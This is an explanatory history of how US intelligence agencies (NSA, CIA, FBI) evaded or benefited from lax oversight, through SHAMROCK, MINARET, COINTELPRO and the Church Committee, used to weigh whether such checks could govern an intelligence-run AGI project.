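# US Intelligence Agencies' Record of Escaping Oversight and What It Implies for Intelligence-Run AI

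## How US intelligence agencies are overseen, and what intelligence-run AI would mean

US intelligence agencies collect and analyze information, much of it secret, for the president, the armed forces and other officials. Some also carry out secret operations abroad. Congressional committees, a special court and several executive branch offices oversee the agencies, largely out of public view, and depend on them for much of what they know. From 1945 on, agencies repeatedly ran programs that Congress, the courts or the public did not know about or had forbidden.

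That history bears on the newer question of who should control advanced artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Such a project would need to keep secrets, catch foreign spies and run very large computing centers, and intelligence agencies have experience in all three. *Intelligence-run AI* is advanced AI that an intelligence agency builds, operates or controls access to, either inside the agency or through private companies. The best available evidence on whether democratic checks could constrain an intelligence-run AGI project is how the same checks have worked on the same agencies before.

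### The agencies

Eighteen organizations make up the US intelligence community, and four offices matter most here. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and makes and breaks codes. President Truman created it by secret order in 1952. In *Intelligence Activities*, the published hearings of the Senate's Church Committee, Senator Frank Church describes it as an immense installation that most Americans had never heard of.

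The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, writes analysis for the president and conducts covert operations. Congress created it in 1947 and denied it police powers and any internal security role. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates federal crimes and hunts spies and terrorists inside the country, so it makes arrests and gathers intelligence on Americans. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the agencies as a group. Congress created the post in December 2004 to take over that role from the director of central intelligence, who had also run the CIA (Snider 2008, *The Agency and the Hill*, a history published by the CIA). The DNI sets priorities and shapes budgets, but the NSA remains under the defense secretary and the FBI under the attorney general.

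### Oversight before 1975

For the CIA's first 28 years, the most senior men in Congress oversaw it through small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees. Richard Russell of Georgia chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee for most of the years from 1951 to 1969 and also sat on Appropriations, and the two Senate subcommittees eventually met as one. According to Snider, the subcommittees began with one or two staff members, usually kept no transcripts and returned documents to the CIA for storage. The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) counts 26 meetings of the Armed Services subcommittee from 1966 through 1975, with none in 1971.

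Members of Congress could have learned more by asking. Leverett Saltonstall, one of Russell's closest colleagues, told the Senate in 1956 that CIA officials were quite willing to talk but that he was reluctant to ask, because there was knowledge he "would rather not have." John Stennis, who took over Armed Services in 1969, believed that once Congress had decided to have an intelligence agency, it had to protect the agency and "shut your eyes some and take what is coming," as quoted in Rick Perlstein's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability* in The Nation. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, offered to brief Stennis on a major operation. Stennis told him to go ahead with it but not to tell him the details, according to *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history page.

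The chairmen's attitude mattered more because the CIA's mandate was loose. The 1947 act allowed the agency to perform "such other functions and duties related to intelligence" as the National Security Council, the president's top security advisers, might direct. That September, the CIA's general counsel advised that Congress had not intended this to cover sabotage and subversion, and that the agency should get Congress's approval first. The Council ordered covert psychological operations in December anyway. The Church Committee found that by 1953 the CIA had major covert operations under way in 48 countries.

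Some members tried to change the arrangement. Mike Mansfield of Montana proposed a joint committee with a professional staff, but the Senate rejected the proposal 59 to 27 in April 1956. The CIA's directors kept urging the existing subcommittees to meet more often, and its legislative counsel later recalled that he could not get members to sit still and listen. But Snider shows that Allen Dulles, the director at the time, wanted those meetings partly as an argument against Mansfield's proposal, and that he gave friendly senators talking points. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing arm, gave up even its limited audits of the CIA in 1962 because it lacked meaningful access.

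### The Church Committee

The old system broke down after Watergate. In 1973 Schlesinger learned that the CIA had developed photographs for a White House operative who was preparing a burglary. He demanded to know what else in the agency's past might cause a scandal. The CIA's inspector general compiled 693 pages, nicknamed the "family jewels," on mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting people and plots to kill Fidel Castro. William Colby, the next director, told four members of Congress about the file, and one of them asked to read it. The public found out about the file on December 22, 1974, when Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement.

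On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a select committee of six Democrats and five Republicans, chaired by Frank Church. None of the men who had led the old CIA subcommittees got a seat. The Senate asked it to establish how far federal agencies had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical activities," and listed 15 subjects to investigate. These included CIA operations inside the United States, FBI intelligence work against citizens, secret executive orders that might conflict with statutes, and whether agencies such as the NSA needed a law to govern them.

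The Church Committee's investigation of US intelligence was the fullest ever held, but the agencies partly controlled what it saw and published. Over 15 months its staff conducted more than 800 interviews and gathered some 110,000 pages, but they never searched an agency's files themselves. Each agency chose what to hand over, and some refused to show their arrangements with informers and foreign services. At the agencies' request, the committee also cut three chapters from the public version of its volume on foreign intelligence, including the one on budgetary oversight.

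Church's committee found that the CIA had sometimes broken the law but had on the whole followed the executive branch's direction, though Church himself had publicly compared the agency to a rogue elephant. The committee traced abuses back through administrations of both parties to Franklin Roosevelt's. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* lists the results of the committee's 96 recommendations: a permanent Senate intelligence committee in 1976, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, and new rules from the attorney general and President Carter. The House created its own intelligence committee in 1977. Congress never passed the detailed charters, one for each major agency, that Church's committee had called a primary task for its successors.

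### The checks in force today

Since 1980 the law has required the agencies to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed." The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) explains that this duty covers significant activities still being planned, as well as illegal activities and serious failures. Committee members can issue subpoenas, question nominees and write restrictions into law, but they cannot veto an operation. They hear of wrongdoing mainly from the people it would embarrass, and they cannot object publicly without exposing classified information. Critics add that too many other committees share jurisdiction, while defenders reply that having more committees means more scrutiny of secret programs.

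Congress has more control through funding than through notice alone, because agencies may spend only on intelligence activities that it has specifically authorized. In 1975, for example, President Ford's officials told six committees, as the law required, about covert aid to two factions in the Angolan civil war. Several senators objected in closed session in early November, but Ford approved another $7 million in the middle of that month. The objectors succeeded only in January 1976, when Congress banned further covert military aid through a defense spending bill. Control through funding is still limited, because most members vote on intelligence budgets without studying the classified details, and they never vote on money from foreign governments or private companies.

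Covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, has extra rules. Under the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 and the laws that replaced it, the president must first make a finding, a formal determination that the operation is important to national security. A finding must now be in writing and may not authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute. The president normally reports it to both intelligence committees before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. These eight can object in private, customarily without staff to advise them, but they cannot stop the operation. A president who gives no advance notice must report "in a timely fashion," but Congress did not specify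 a number of days. Agencies do not need a finding for ordinary intelligence gathering, and they would not need one to build a powerful AI system unless they used it for covert action.

FISA requires the government to seek approval from a special court for wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States. The chief justice picks the court's 11 members from among sitting federal judges. To approve an ordinary application, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. The judges sit in secret and usually hear only from government lawyers, although since 2015 they have been able to call on outside experts in significant cases. They have no investigators of their own, so their rulings depend on the facts officials give them. Officials can also bypass the court. Congress made FISA one of the "exclusive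 means" for such surveillance, yet after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agencies secretly began surveillance without warrants, as former Church Committee staff recount in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight* (2015).

Most collection abroad falls outside FISA and under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order assigns each agency its tasks and requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they handle information about Americans. No judge reviews this collection in advance. Because a president can rewrite the order without asking Congress, it restrains an agency acting on its own much better than one acting on the president's wishes.

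Inspectors general investigate agencies from within. Congress gave the CIA an independent one in 1989, after the Iran-Contra scandal convinced members that the agency would not police itself. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them. Inspectors general can read files that outsiders cannot, and they can recommend changes but not impose them. The CIA's inspector general must report serious problems to the intelligence committees. The CIA director can halt an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain why to the committees.

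The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) may examine classified counterterrorism programs and publish what it finds. It cannot end a program or examine programs unrelated to terrorism. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

Anyone whom an agency has harmed can also, in principle, sue in the ordinary courts. Plaintiffs must first show a concrete injury, which is hard when the surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations could not sue because they had not shown that the government was intercepting their calls or was certain to do so.

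Plaintiffs who get further may run into the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and should not insist on seeing the document if the circumstances already make the danger clear. If the claim succeeds, the plaintiff cannot use the evidence, however badly the case needs it. If the suit cannot go on without exposing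 secrets, the judge dismisses it.

The Air Force eventually declassified the accident report, which described neglected maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. When the families sued again, a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, reasoning that the report might still have revealed something about the bomber itself. An older rule, from *Totten v. United States* (1876), bars lawsuits over secret espionage contracts altogether, which could matter to any company that works for an agency in secret.

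### Three degrees of intelligence-run AI

More of these checks would apply to an AI system, or fewer, depending on how closely an agency is involved with it. In the closest arrangement, the agency runs the project itself. Its own employees and cleared contractors train the model, its director is responsible for the work, and the money comes from the classified intelligence budget. The NSA has always run its codebreaking this way. The intelligence committees would clearly have jurisdiction, and hardly anyone else would need to know the project existed.

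In a looser arrangement, another department, perhaps Energy or Defense, would build the system, and an intelligence agency would handle security by vetting the staff, guarding the model against theft and deciding who could know what. People who propose a "Manhattan Project for AI" tend to mean something like this. The agency would not set the project's goals, but its control over clearances would give it a good deal of influence over who could object from the inside and how much Congress heard.

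In the loosest arrangement, private laboratories build and own the models, and an agency tests them and has a say in whether they are released or who may use them. The NSA already helps test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Existing checks fit this arrangement worst because Congress designed them for what agencies do themselves, and here investors pay for the models and company employees build them. If an official quietly asked a laboratory to hold back a model, or to give the government a version with fewer restrictions, the request might involve no presidential finding, court order or budget line.

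### Escape and acquiescence

Whether the checks could work in any of these arrangements depends on why they failed before. One explanation is *escape*, in which an agency uses concealment or deceit to act without its overseers' knowledge or against their orders. The other is *acquiescence*, in which the overseers know what the agency is doing, or could easily learn, and choose not to ask or act. Better access to files, technical experts on committee staffs and penalties for lying to Congress would all make escape harder, but they would do little about a chairman who does not want to know. To reduce acquiescence, the overseers themselves would have to change, or have more to lose by failing to ask or act.

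The period before 1975 offers evidence of both escape and acquiescence. The subcommittees had not known about the CIA's domestic spying, which looks like escape. Chile is harder to classify. The CIA carried out 33 approved covert projects there between 1963 and 1974 and briefed Congress in some fashion on eight. The Church Committee's staff blamed both the agency, which had not volunteered details, and Congress, which had mostly not asked for them. Lucien Nedzi, chairman of the House subcommittee, was the one member who asked to read the "family jewels," and he took no further action on the compilation in his subcommittee after reading it. He acquiesced, though perhaps not out of indifference. In 1973 he told an interviewer that, 26 years after the CIA's founding, the scope of real congressional oversight was still "unformed and uncertain."

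## SHAMROCK and MINARET, the NSA's interception of Americans' messages

From August 1945 to May 1975, in an operation code-named SHAMROCK, the NSA and the Army offices that preceded it collected copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. From the early 1960s until 1973, the NSA also searched the international messages it intercepted, including SHAMROCK's telegrams, for the names of particular Americans. Other agencies supplied most of these names on "watch lists," and the NSA code-named the searches MINARET in 1969. No judge issued a warrant for either program. The fullest account of both is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a chapter of the Church Committee's final report of 1976. It describes SHAMROCK as probably the largest government interception program that had ever affected Americans.

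### What the telegraph companies asked for

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. On August 18, 1945, days after Japan surrendered, the Army's Signal Security Agency sent two men to New York to ask ITT, RCA and Western Union to let it go on copying foreign governments' telegrams. An ITT official refused. A Western Union vice president agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The two men went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president agreed on the same condition as Western Union. RCA's president was willing too, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

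The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph employees from disclosing messages to outsiders, with few exceptions. The Army's and Navy's chief lawyers thought the plan legal, but the executives doubted that a civilian court would agree. They also feared that the telegraph workers' union would report them. Even so, ITT and Western Union were taking part by September 1, and RCA by October 9. The Church Committee found no document showing that the attorney general, Tom Clark, had given the assurance the companies wanted. In March 1946 an Army officer wrote that Western Union and RCA were in a precarious position because nobody had established that the operation was legal.

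In 1947 the companies again asked for assurances, this time from the president as well. On December 16 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that their help was essential and that they would not face prosecution. He warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office told the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees about its position with the companies, and proposed amending the law to let agencies chosen by the president obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate committee approved the amendment in closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want the matter discussed on the Senate floor, and the bill apparently went no further. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, renewed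 the assurances in 1949. As far as later investigators could discover, the companies never asked again.

At least two senior members of Congress therefore knew in 1948 that the government wanted telegrams the companies probably could not legally hand over. They acquiesced, but the amendment would have covered only foreign governments' messages, and SHAMROCK later took in more than that.

### From paper to magnetic tape

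RCA did not want its employees to sort messages for the Army, so it handed over the punched paper tapes of all its international traffic, and Army staff picked out the foreign messages by hand in RCA's New York office. ITT also gave access to everything. The two companies together carried about 70 percent of the country's international telegrams and similar traffic, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*. Western Union's own employees microfilmed only certain foreign traffic, and a courier collected the film at about four in the morning.

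SHAMROCK collected Americans' private telegrams from the beginning, but for years there were too many messages for anyone to search by content. That changed when RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963, followed by ITT in about 1965. By 1964 the NSA could run RCA's tapes through a computer that picked out messages matching its selection criteria, which could include the names on the watch lists. The NSA estimated that in SHAMROCK's last two or three years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked whether the NSA was selecting Americans' telegrams, and the NSA never told them it was.

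At first, couriers carried the magnetic tapes from New York to NSA headquarters in Maryland and back on the same day. In 1966 Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, asked the CIA for somewhere closer to copy them. The CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company. The CIA withdrew in 1973 because its general counsel objected to CIA operations inside the United States, and the NSA moved the copying to another office nearby.

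Few people were in a position to question SHAMROCK. Many NSA employees had heard of it, but only the director, the deputy director and one lower-level manager were responsible for it, and only two people held the manager's job between 1952 and 1975. Snider writes in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, a memoir of his time as a lawyer on the Church Committee's staff, that Tordella sometimes went years without hearing anything about the program. Tordella testified that, to the best of his knowledge, no president after Truman had known of it. He had briefed Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in 1973 and was "quite sure" that an earlier secretary, Melvin Laird, had known. He also thought that Attorney General John Mitchell had learned of it in 1970, but Mitchell could not recall being told.

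The mid-level company managers who inherited the arrangement assumed it was valid. NSA documents show that in February 1968 a vice president of Western Union International, by then a separate company, came across an NSA microfilm machine in the transmission room. When the company asked the NSA's courier to explain it, he said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company did not fully end its participation until 1972.

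The executive branch's own rules were no more effective. From 1958 a secret National Security Council directive excluded "unencrypted written communications" from the NSA's interception work. Ordinary telegrams seem to fit that description, but the NSA maintained that the phrase covered only letters and other messages not sent electronically.

### How Americans got onto the watch lists

Analysts searched intercepted messages for the names, words and phrases on a watch list. Most of the names had always been foreign. In the early 1960s the FBI supplied the names of some Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service listed the people it protected so that the NSA could pick up threats against them.

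The main effort against Americans began on October 20, 1967, when General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, asked the NSA for any evidence that foreign governments were controlling or influencing American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organizations. The White House, the attorney general and the FBI had been pressing the Army to look into unrest. A senior NSA official later described the request as unprecedented, but the agency's director, Marshall Carter, accepted it within a day. Carter informed every member of the United States Intelligence Board, the interagency body that set the NSA's priorities, but the board never discussed or approved putting Americans on the watch list. NSA officials later argued that its members had approved the practice by sending in names.

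Agencies sent those names directly to the NSA, at first sometimes by telephone or in person. The FBI submitted about 950 Americans and the Secret Service about 180. The CIA and military intelligence submitted fewer, and the NSA itself added 50 to 75, such as the officers of groups already on a list. A single name could bring in a lot of other people's correspondence, because analysts looked for messages to, from or mentioning the person. Listing an organization could expose all its members. One message the NSA picked up only mentioned a senator's wife. Another was a correspondent's report from Southeast Asia to a magazine in New York.

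A separate list dealt with drugs. In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs suspected that dealers were calling South America from public telephones in New York. It believed it could not legally tap the telephones, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits. This avoided the limits on wiretaps and picked up far more people than a wiretap would have, because the circuits carried calls from cities all over the country. The bureau also gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans.

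From late 1972 the CIA helped with the drug monitoring, because the NSA did not want to give Americans' names to the young servicemen at its listening station. The CIA stopped after about three months, when its general counsel advised that the work was law enforcement, which its charter forbade. The Rockefeller Commission, President Ford's 1975 inquiry into the CIA, concluded that the CIA had told its staff not to collect information on American traffickers. The Church Committee then found a November 1972 CIA memo showing that the CIA had received the Americans' names and was working from them. NSA officials confirmed this in testimony, although the NSA had destroyed all its records of the drug program in late summer 1973.

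### The 1969 charter

On July 1, 1969, an assistant director of the NSA issued a charter for MINARET. It covered foreign attempts to influence American groups and Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances," whether or not they had a foreign connection. An "equally important aspect," according to the charter, was to restrict knowledge of the NSA's role in collecting the information.

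The NSA normally gave each intelligence report a serial number and filed it. But from 1967 it classified messages between two Americans Top Secret, marked them "For Background Use Only," left off the serial number and did not name itself as the source. MINARET's charter extended this treatment to any message to, from or mentioning an American. Officials could not use the reports in formal studies, and the NSA asked some agencies to destroy them or return them within two weeks. The agency's internal history, quoted in Unredacted's *FOIA Request Filed for National Security Agency Watch List That Included Threats* (2013), says the reports "were designed to look like HUMINT," meaning information from human sources.

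NSA officials told the committee that the secrecy was meant to protect the agency's methods and Americans' privacy. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* concedes that the methods needed protecting, but points out that the NSA did not keep even its most sensitive foreign intelligence this secret. Benson Buffham, the deputy director after Tordella, testified that he thought intercepting messages between two Americans was outside the agency's mission. The secrecy therefore looks like an attempt to escape oversight.

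But the officials who might have stopped the program knew something about it. In January 1971 the NSA's director, Noel Gayler, discussed "NSA's Contribution to Domestic Intelligence" with Mitchell and Laird, then sent them a memo under that title. The memo described monitoring for drug trafficking and foreign support of subversion, but did not mention watch lists. Buffham recorded that he had shown it to Mitchell in person and that Laird had agreed to it. Gayler later showed it to Mitchell's successor, Richard Kleindienst, and Tordella helped brief Schlesinger on the watch list in 1973. Mitchell, Laird and Kleindienst all told the committee they did not remember the watch lists. The committee concluded that at least two attorneys general and two defense secretaries were generally aware that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and that none of them tried to stop it.

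### How many Americans, and who

Published counts of the Americans on the lists range from 600 to more than 1,600, mainly because they measure different things. About 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list between 1967 and 1973. At the peak in early 1973, the NSA was watching for 600 Americans and 6,000 foreign names at once. The NSA's internal history, as quoted by Lawfare, gives a total of over 1,600 without explanation, but adding the 450 Americans on the drug list to the 1,200 comes to about the same number. The much larger figure of 75,000 is the number of Americans on whom the NSA kept files between 1952 and 1974. A passing mention in an intercepted message could be enough to start a file.

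For decades the government kept most of the names secret. In 2013, after the National Security Archive, a private research group, filed an appeal, a federal panel released seven names from the NSA's written history (National Security Archive, 2013). They were the civil rights leaders Martin Luther King and Whitney Young, the boxer Muhammad Ali, the New York Times columnist Tom Wicker, the humorist Art Buchwald, and two sitting senators, Frank Church and Howard Baker. Both senators later served on the committee that investigated the NSA. Most of the seven had criticized the Vietnam War. Baker supported it, and the Archive's historians did not know why the NSA had targeted him. They suggest the agency may have picked up some of his messages because it reported to Presidents Johnson and Nixon on what prominent Americans were saying abroad.

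The lists produced about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973. The NSA had destroyed the material from the two earlier years, so no count survives for them. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters, and an FBI official testified that very little of the product had been any good. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director from August 1973, defended the wider effort. He told the committee that the agency's work had helped prevent a major terrorist act and stop some large drug shipments.

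### How MINARET ended

*United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith, was the Supreme Court ruling that did most to end MINARET. The government had used warrantless wiretaps in a case against three people charged with conspiring to destroy government property, and it had no evidence of foreign involvement. The Court held that the president's duty to protect the country did not allow warrantless wiretaps of domestic groups, but it did not decide whether the president could order them against foreign powers or their agents. The ruling concerned wiretaps and did not mention MINARET, but it cast obvious doubt on a program that searched for the messages of American protesters.

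*Keith* alone did not stop the NSA. The watch list was longest more than six months after the ruling. The agency became more worried in 1973, as courts began to make the government reveal its surveillance of criminal defendants. In one case, some of the defendants belonged to a group that the FBI and Secret Service had put on the list in 1971, and the NSA had distributed their messages. On August 28, NSA officials explained this to Henry Petersen, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, and told him they opposed any disclosure. Petersen had not known about the lists before. The government moved to drop the prosecution rather than describe the lists in court.

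Petersen asked the FBI how *Keith* affected its requests to the NSA. FBI Director Clarence Kelley replied that the ruling did not apply, because the NSA did not know whose names might turn up in what it collected. His argument was hard to defend, since the FBI had supplied most of the names.

Attorney General Elliot Richardson agreed with Petersen. On October 1, 1973, he wrote to Allen that the legality of the watch lists was questionable after *Keith*, and told him to stop giving the results to the FBI and Secret Service. Richardson also told the NSA to refuse any agency's request for purely domestic intelligence, though it could still pass on relevant information it came across in routine foreign collection. Allen, who had already suspended distribution in August, replied that the agency had only ever collected listed Americans' messages as "an incidental and unintended act," and that its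 current practice already met Richardson's standard. That fall the NSA stopped accepting Americans' names from other agencies.

NSA's later account, *The Time of Investigations, Part 1 of 2*, gives Allen more of the credit, saying he believed that the lists violated constitutional rights and closed the program after talking to the attorney general. He may well have believed that, but his letter to Richardson did not concede it. The Church Committee attributed the closure more to *Keith* and to the NSA's fear that trials would expose its methods. It also warned that the executive branch could restart watch lists at any time because no statute prohibited them.

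### How the Senate found SHAMROCK

Richardson's letter did not mention telegrams, and SHAMROCK continued for another 19 months. When Snider and a colleague began to investigate the NSA in early 1975, they learned almost nothing from Congress. The Senate's Armed Services and Appropriations Committees each had one staff member cleared for NSA information, and neither knew of any cause for concern. "You've got to understand," one told Snider, "they focus on foreign targets."

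Congress did have some oversight of the NSA. According to testimony drafted for Allen, included in the White House's *Presidential Handwriting, 10/28/1975* (1975), the NSA appeared before congressional committees every year to justify its budget. Auditors from the General Accounting Office had worked inside the agency since 1955. Neither the hearings nor the auditors exposed SHAMROCK. According to the NSA's own history, the members who dominated the budget committees mostly preferred not to get involved in intelligence matters.

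The committee got its breakthrough in May 1975, when the Rockefeller Commission gave it the CIA's "family jewels," a file that mentioned the Manhattan office where the NSA copied telegrams. Snider asked the NSA about the office in June and got no answer. In July the agency offered to brief only Church and the committee's senior Republican, John Tower. It agreed to brief Snider after the New York Times reported in August that the NSA had been eavesdropping on Americans' international messages. In September he spent a Sunday afternoon at Tordella's house hearing the rest.

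Schlesinger had already ended SHAMROCK by then, on May 15. The NSA told the committee that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown. The second reason is easy to believe, since the Rockefeller Commission had interviewed CIA officials about the Manhattan office in March. Other government accounts date the end of the program differently, with the White House file giving March 1975 and the NSA's history crediting Allen with ending it in the early 1970s. The Church Committee's date is the best supported, because the committee saw a handwritten memo by Allen, dated May 12, that recorded Schlesinger's decision.

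### The White House and the open hearing

President Ford's officials tried to keep the NSA's work out of public hearings. On October 7, 1975, Attorney General Edward Levi asked Church, on Ford's behalf, to postpone hearings planned for the next two days, and the committee agreed. A House subcommittee chaired by Bella Abzug of New York was harder to manage, because it had gone directly to the telegraph companies. Several senior officials visited Abzug on October 22 to ask her to cancel her hearing, and Levi came in person the next day, moments before it began. Abzug held the hearing anyway, and within hours, according to the Committee on Government Operations, the Church Committee voted to hold public hearings after all.

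The White House file shows that Ford's advisers weighed their options on October 27, after the Senate committee had rejected closed hearings by six votes to three. They thought refusing to send a witness would protect the NSA, but critics might call it a cover-up, and Abzug's subcommittee might then do more damage than a carefully managed Senate session. Ford let Allen testify about the watch lists but not about SHAMROCK, which none of his advisers wanted to discuss in public, mainly because they wanted to protect the companies.

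Allen testified on October 29. The day before, Church and a bare quorum of his committee had agreed, without a formal vote, to publish Snider's report on SHAMROCK. Ford telephoned Church and other members and asked them to reconsider. Over the next few days Levi made the president's case to the committee in person, objecting above all to naming the companies. Snider had also privately argued against naming them, because he thought exposure would discourage other firms from helping the government. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had owed their customers privacy. The members voted largely along party lines to publish, and on November 6 Church read the report aloud, including the companies' names. More than 20 years later, Snider wrote that he knew of no other occasion when a congressional committee had voted to publish information over a president's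 claim that it was classified.

The administration went further with Abzug. In February 1976 Ford claimed executive privilege, a president's right to withhold certain information, over records her subcommittee had subpoenaed. Levi asked RCA and Western Union International, both private companies, to honor the claim. They testified and handed over records anyway, including an eight-year-old list of NSA targets from Western Union. Five current and former government employees refused to testify, and the subcommittee voted to cite them for contempt. It dropped the matter after obtaining documents it wanted.

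In March 1976, as the Senate investigators were finishing their final report, the Defense Department told Snider that a junior NSA employee had discovered a file on SHAMROCK. Nine more documents turned up at the National Archives in April. These papers revealed the 1945 visits to the companies and Forrestal's approach to Congress in 1948. Snider found the timing highly suspicious, but the committee was about to close and could not investigate.

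### No prosecutions and no damages

Justice Department lawyers had meanwhile been considering whether to charge anyone. In a draft summary of March 1977, which The Intercept published as *Department of Justice Prosecutive Summary into NSA and CIA Criminal Activities* (2014), they reviewed 23 kinds of questionable surveillance and recommended ending the inquiry, and no prosecutions followed.

The lawyers thought a jury would struggle to find criminal intent. They wrote that presidents and cabinet officers had known about one operation, whose name censors removed, and had done nothing, which let agency staff believe they had approval. On MINARET, they cited the Church Committee's finding that no statute controlled the NSA's interception work. They added that a trial would expose secret methods and invite each official to blame a superior, living or dead. The summary concludes that if the agencies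 had too much discretion and too little accountability, that was "a 35-year failing of Presidents and the Congress." The argument has some force, given what Mitchell and Laird had been told. But the lawyers also reported no case of surveillance for partisan political purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a watch list that included two senators and a humorist.

Civil suits also failed. In *Halkin v. Helms*, opponents of the Vietnam War sued intelligence officials and the telegraph companies over both programs, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege. The trial judge accepted the privilege for MINARET but rejected it for SHAMROCK, because Congress had already published so much. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld the privilege for both, ruling that even confirming or denying that the NSA had acquired a particular person's messages could reveal secrets. The plaintiffs continued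 with a claim that the CIA had submitted their names for the watch lists. In 1982 the same court ruled that this was not enough without proof that the NSA had intercepted their messages, which the privilege prevented them from obtaining.

Congress had responded in October 1978 with FISA, whose court-order requirement also covered watch lists of Americans inside the United States.

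## COINTELPRO, CHAOS and mail opening by the FBI and CIA

The FBI and CIA, which received many of the reports from the NSA's watch lists, also ran their own programs against American dissenters. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI tried to break up political groups through a series of operations called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program." The CIA secretly opened letters between the United States and communist countries until 1973, and from 1967 to 1974 it kept files on antiwar and Black activists in an operation code-named CHAOS.

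### From watching people to disrupting their lives

In COINTELPRO, the FBI tried to stop people's activities, not just monitor them, using methods it had used against foreign spies. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study based on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents.

FBI officials told the committee that they began the first program, against the Communist Party, because the Supreme Court had made it impossible to prosecute the party's members for advocating revolution. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the program started in August 1956, ten months before *Yates v. United States*, the ruling that did most to end such prosecutions. The FBI also wanted other ways to weaken the party from inside because earlier trials had exposed more than 100 of its informants.

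The FBI added programs against the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and other white racist groups in 1964, "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" in 1967 and the New Left in 1968. Except in the Klan program, the FBI targeted far more than the groups named in the titles. The "Hate Groups" program covered Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) and most Black student groups. The New Left program's supervisor could define its target only as "more or less an attitude."

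### How headquarters approved an action

Ideas for COINTELPRO operations usually came from the FBI's field offices. An agent sent a written proposal to headquarters under the COINTELPRO caption, and the supervisor of the program concerned passed it up the hierarchy with a recommendation. Field offices could not act without approval from the assistant director in charge of the Domestic Intelligence Division or someone more senior. Many proposals went on to one of the FBI's top three officials, who included the director, J. Edgar Hoover.

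FBI headquarters worried most about "embarrassment to the Bureau," which meant public criticism or a target discovering the FBI's interest. Agents therefore wrote anonymous letters on paper bought in ordinary shops. For riskier proposals, supervisors weighed the likely harm to the target against the expected benefit. The New Left supervisor testified that before sending a letter meant to break up a marriage, he would want to know how a separation would help disrupt the movement.

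FBI field offices proposed 3,247 COINTELPRO actions, and headquarters approved 2,370 of them. More than half of the approved actions were aimed at the Communist Party. Offices had to report any results, usually every 90 days, and could claim a result even if they weren't sure their action had caused it. Even so, they reported results from only 527 actions. FBI inspectors checked that offices were taking part and following the procedure, but the assistant director in charge of inspections testified that he did not examine whether the program was proper.

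Some actions were petty, such as mailing Reader's Digest articles to college administrators, but others could ruin people. Agents arranged a tax audit of a professor to distract him from politics, and got an Urban League employee fired by approaching a source at a foundation that funded the League. They wrote to husbands and wives accusing their spouses of affairs, and one office listed a couple's separation as a "tangible result."

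The FBI also encouraged violence. It planned an anonymous letter telling the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a Chicago gang, that the Black Panthers had ordered a "hit" on him, hoping to provoke reprisals against the Panthers' leaders. After a series of shootings and beatings in San Diego, the local office credited COINTELPRO with "a substantial amount of the unrest." Agents also falsely labeled some Panthers as informants. They did this at least twice after two party members had died because others suspected them of informing. George Moore, the section chief responsible, testified that no one had died because of this technique in his area. Asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied, "it just happened that way."

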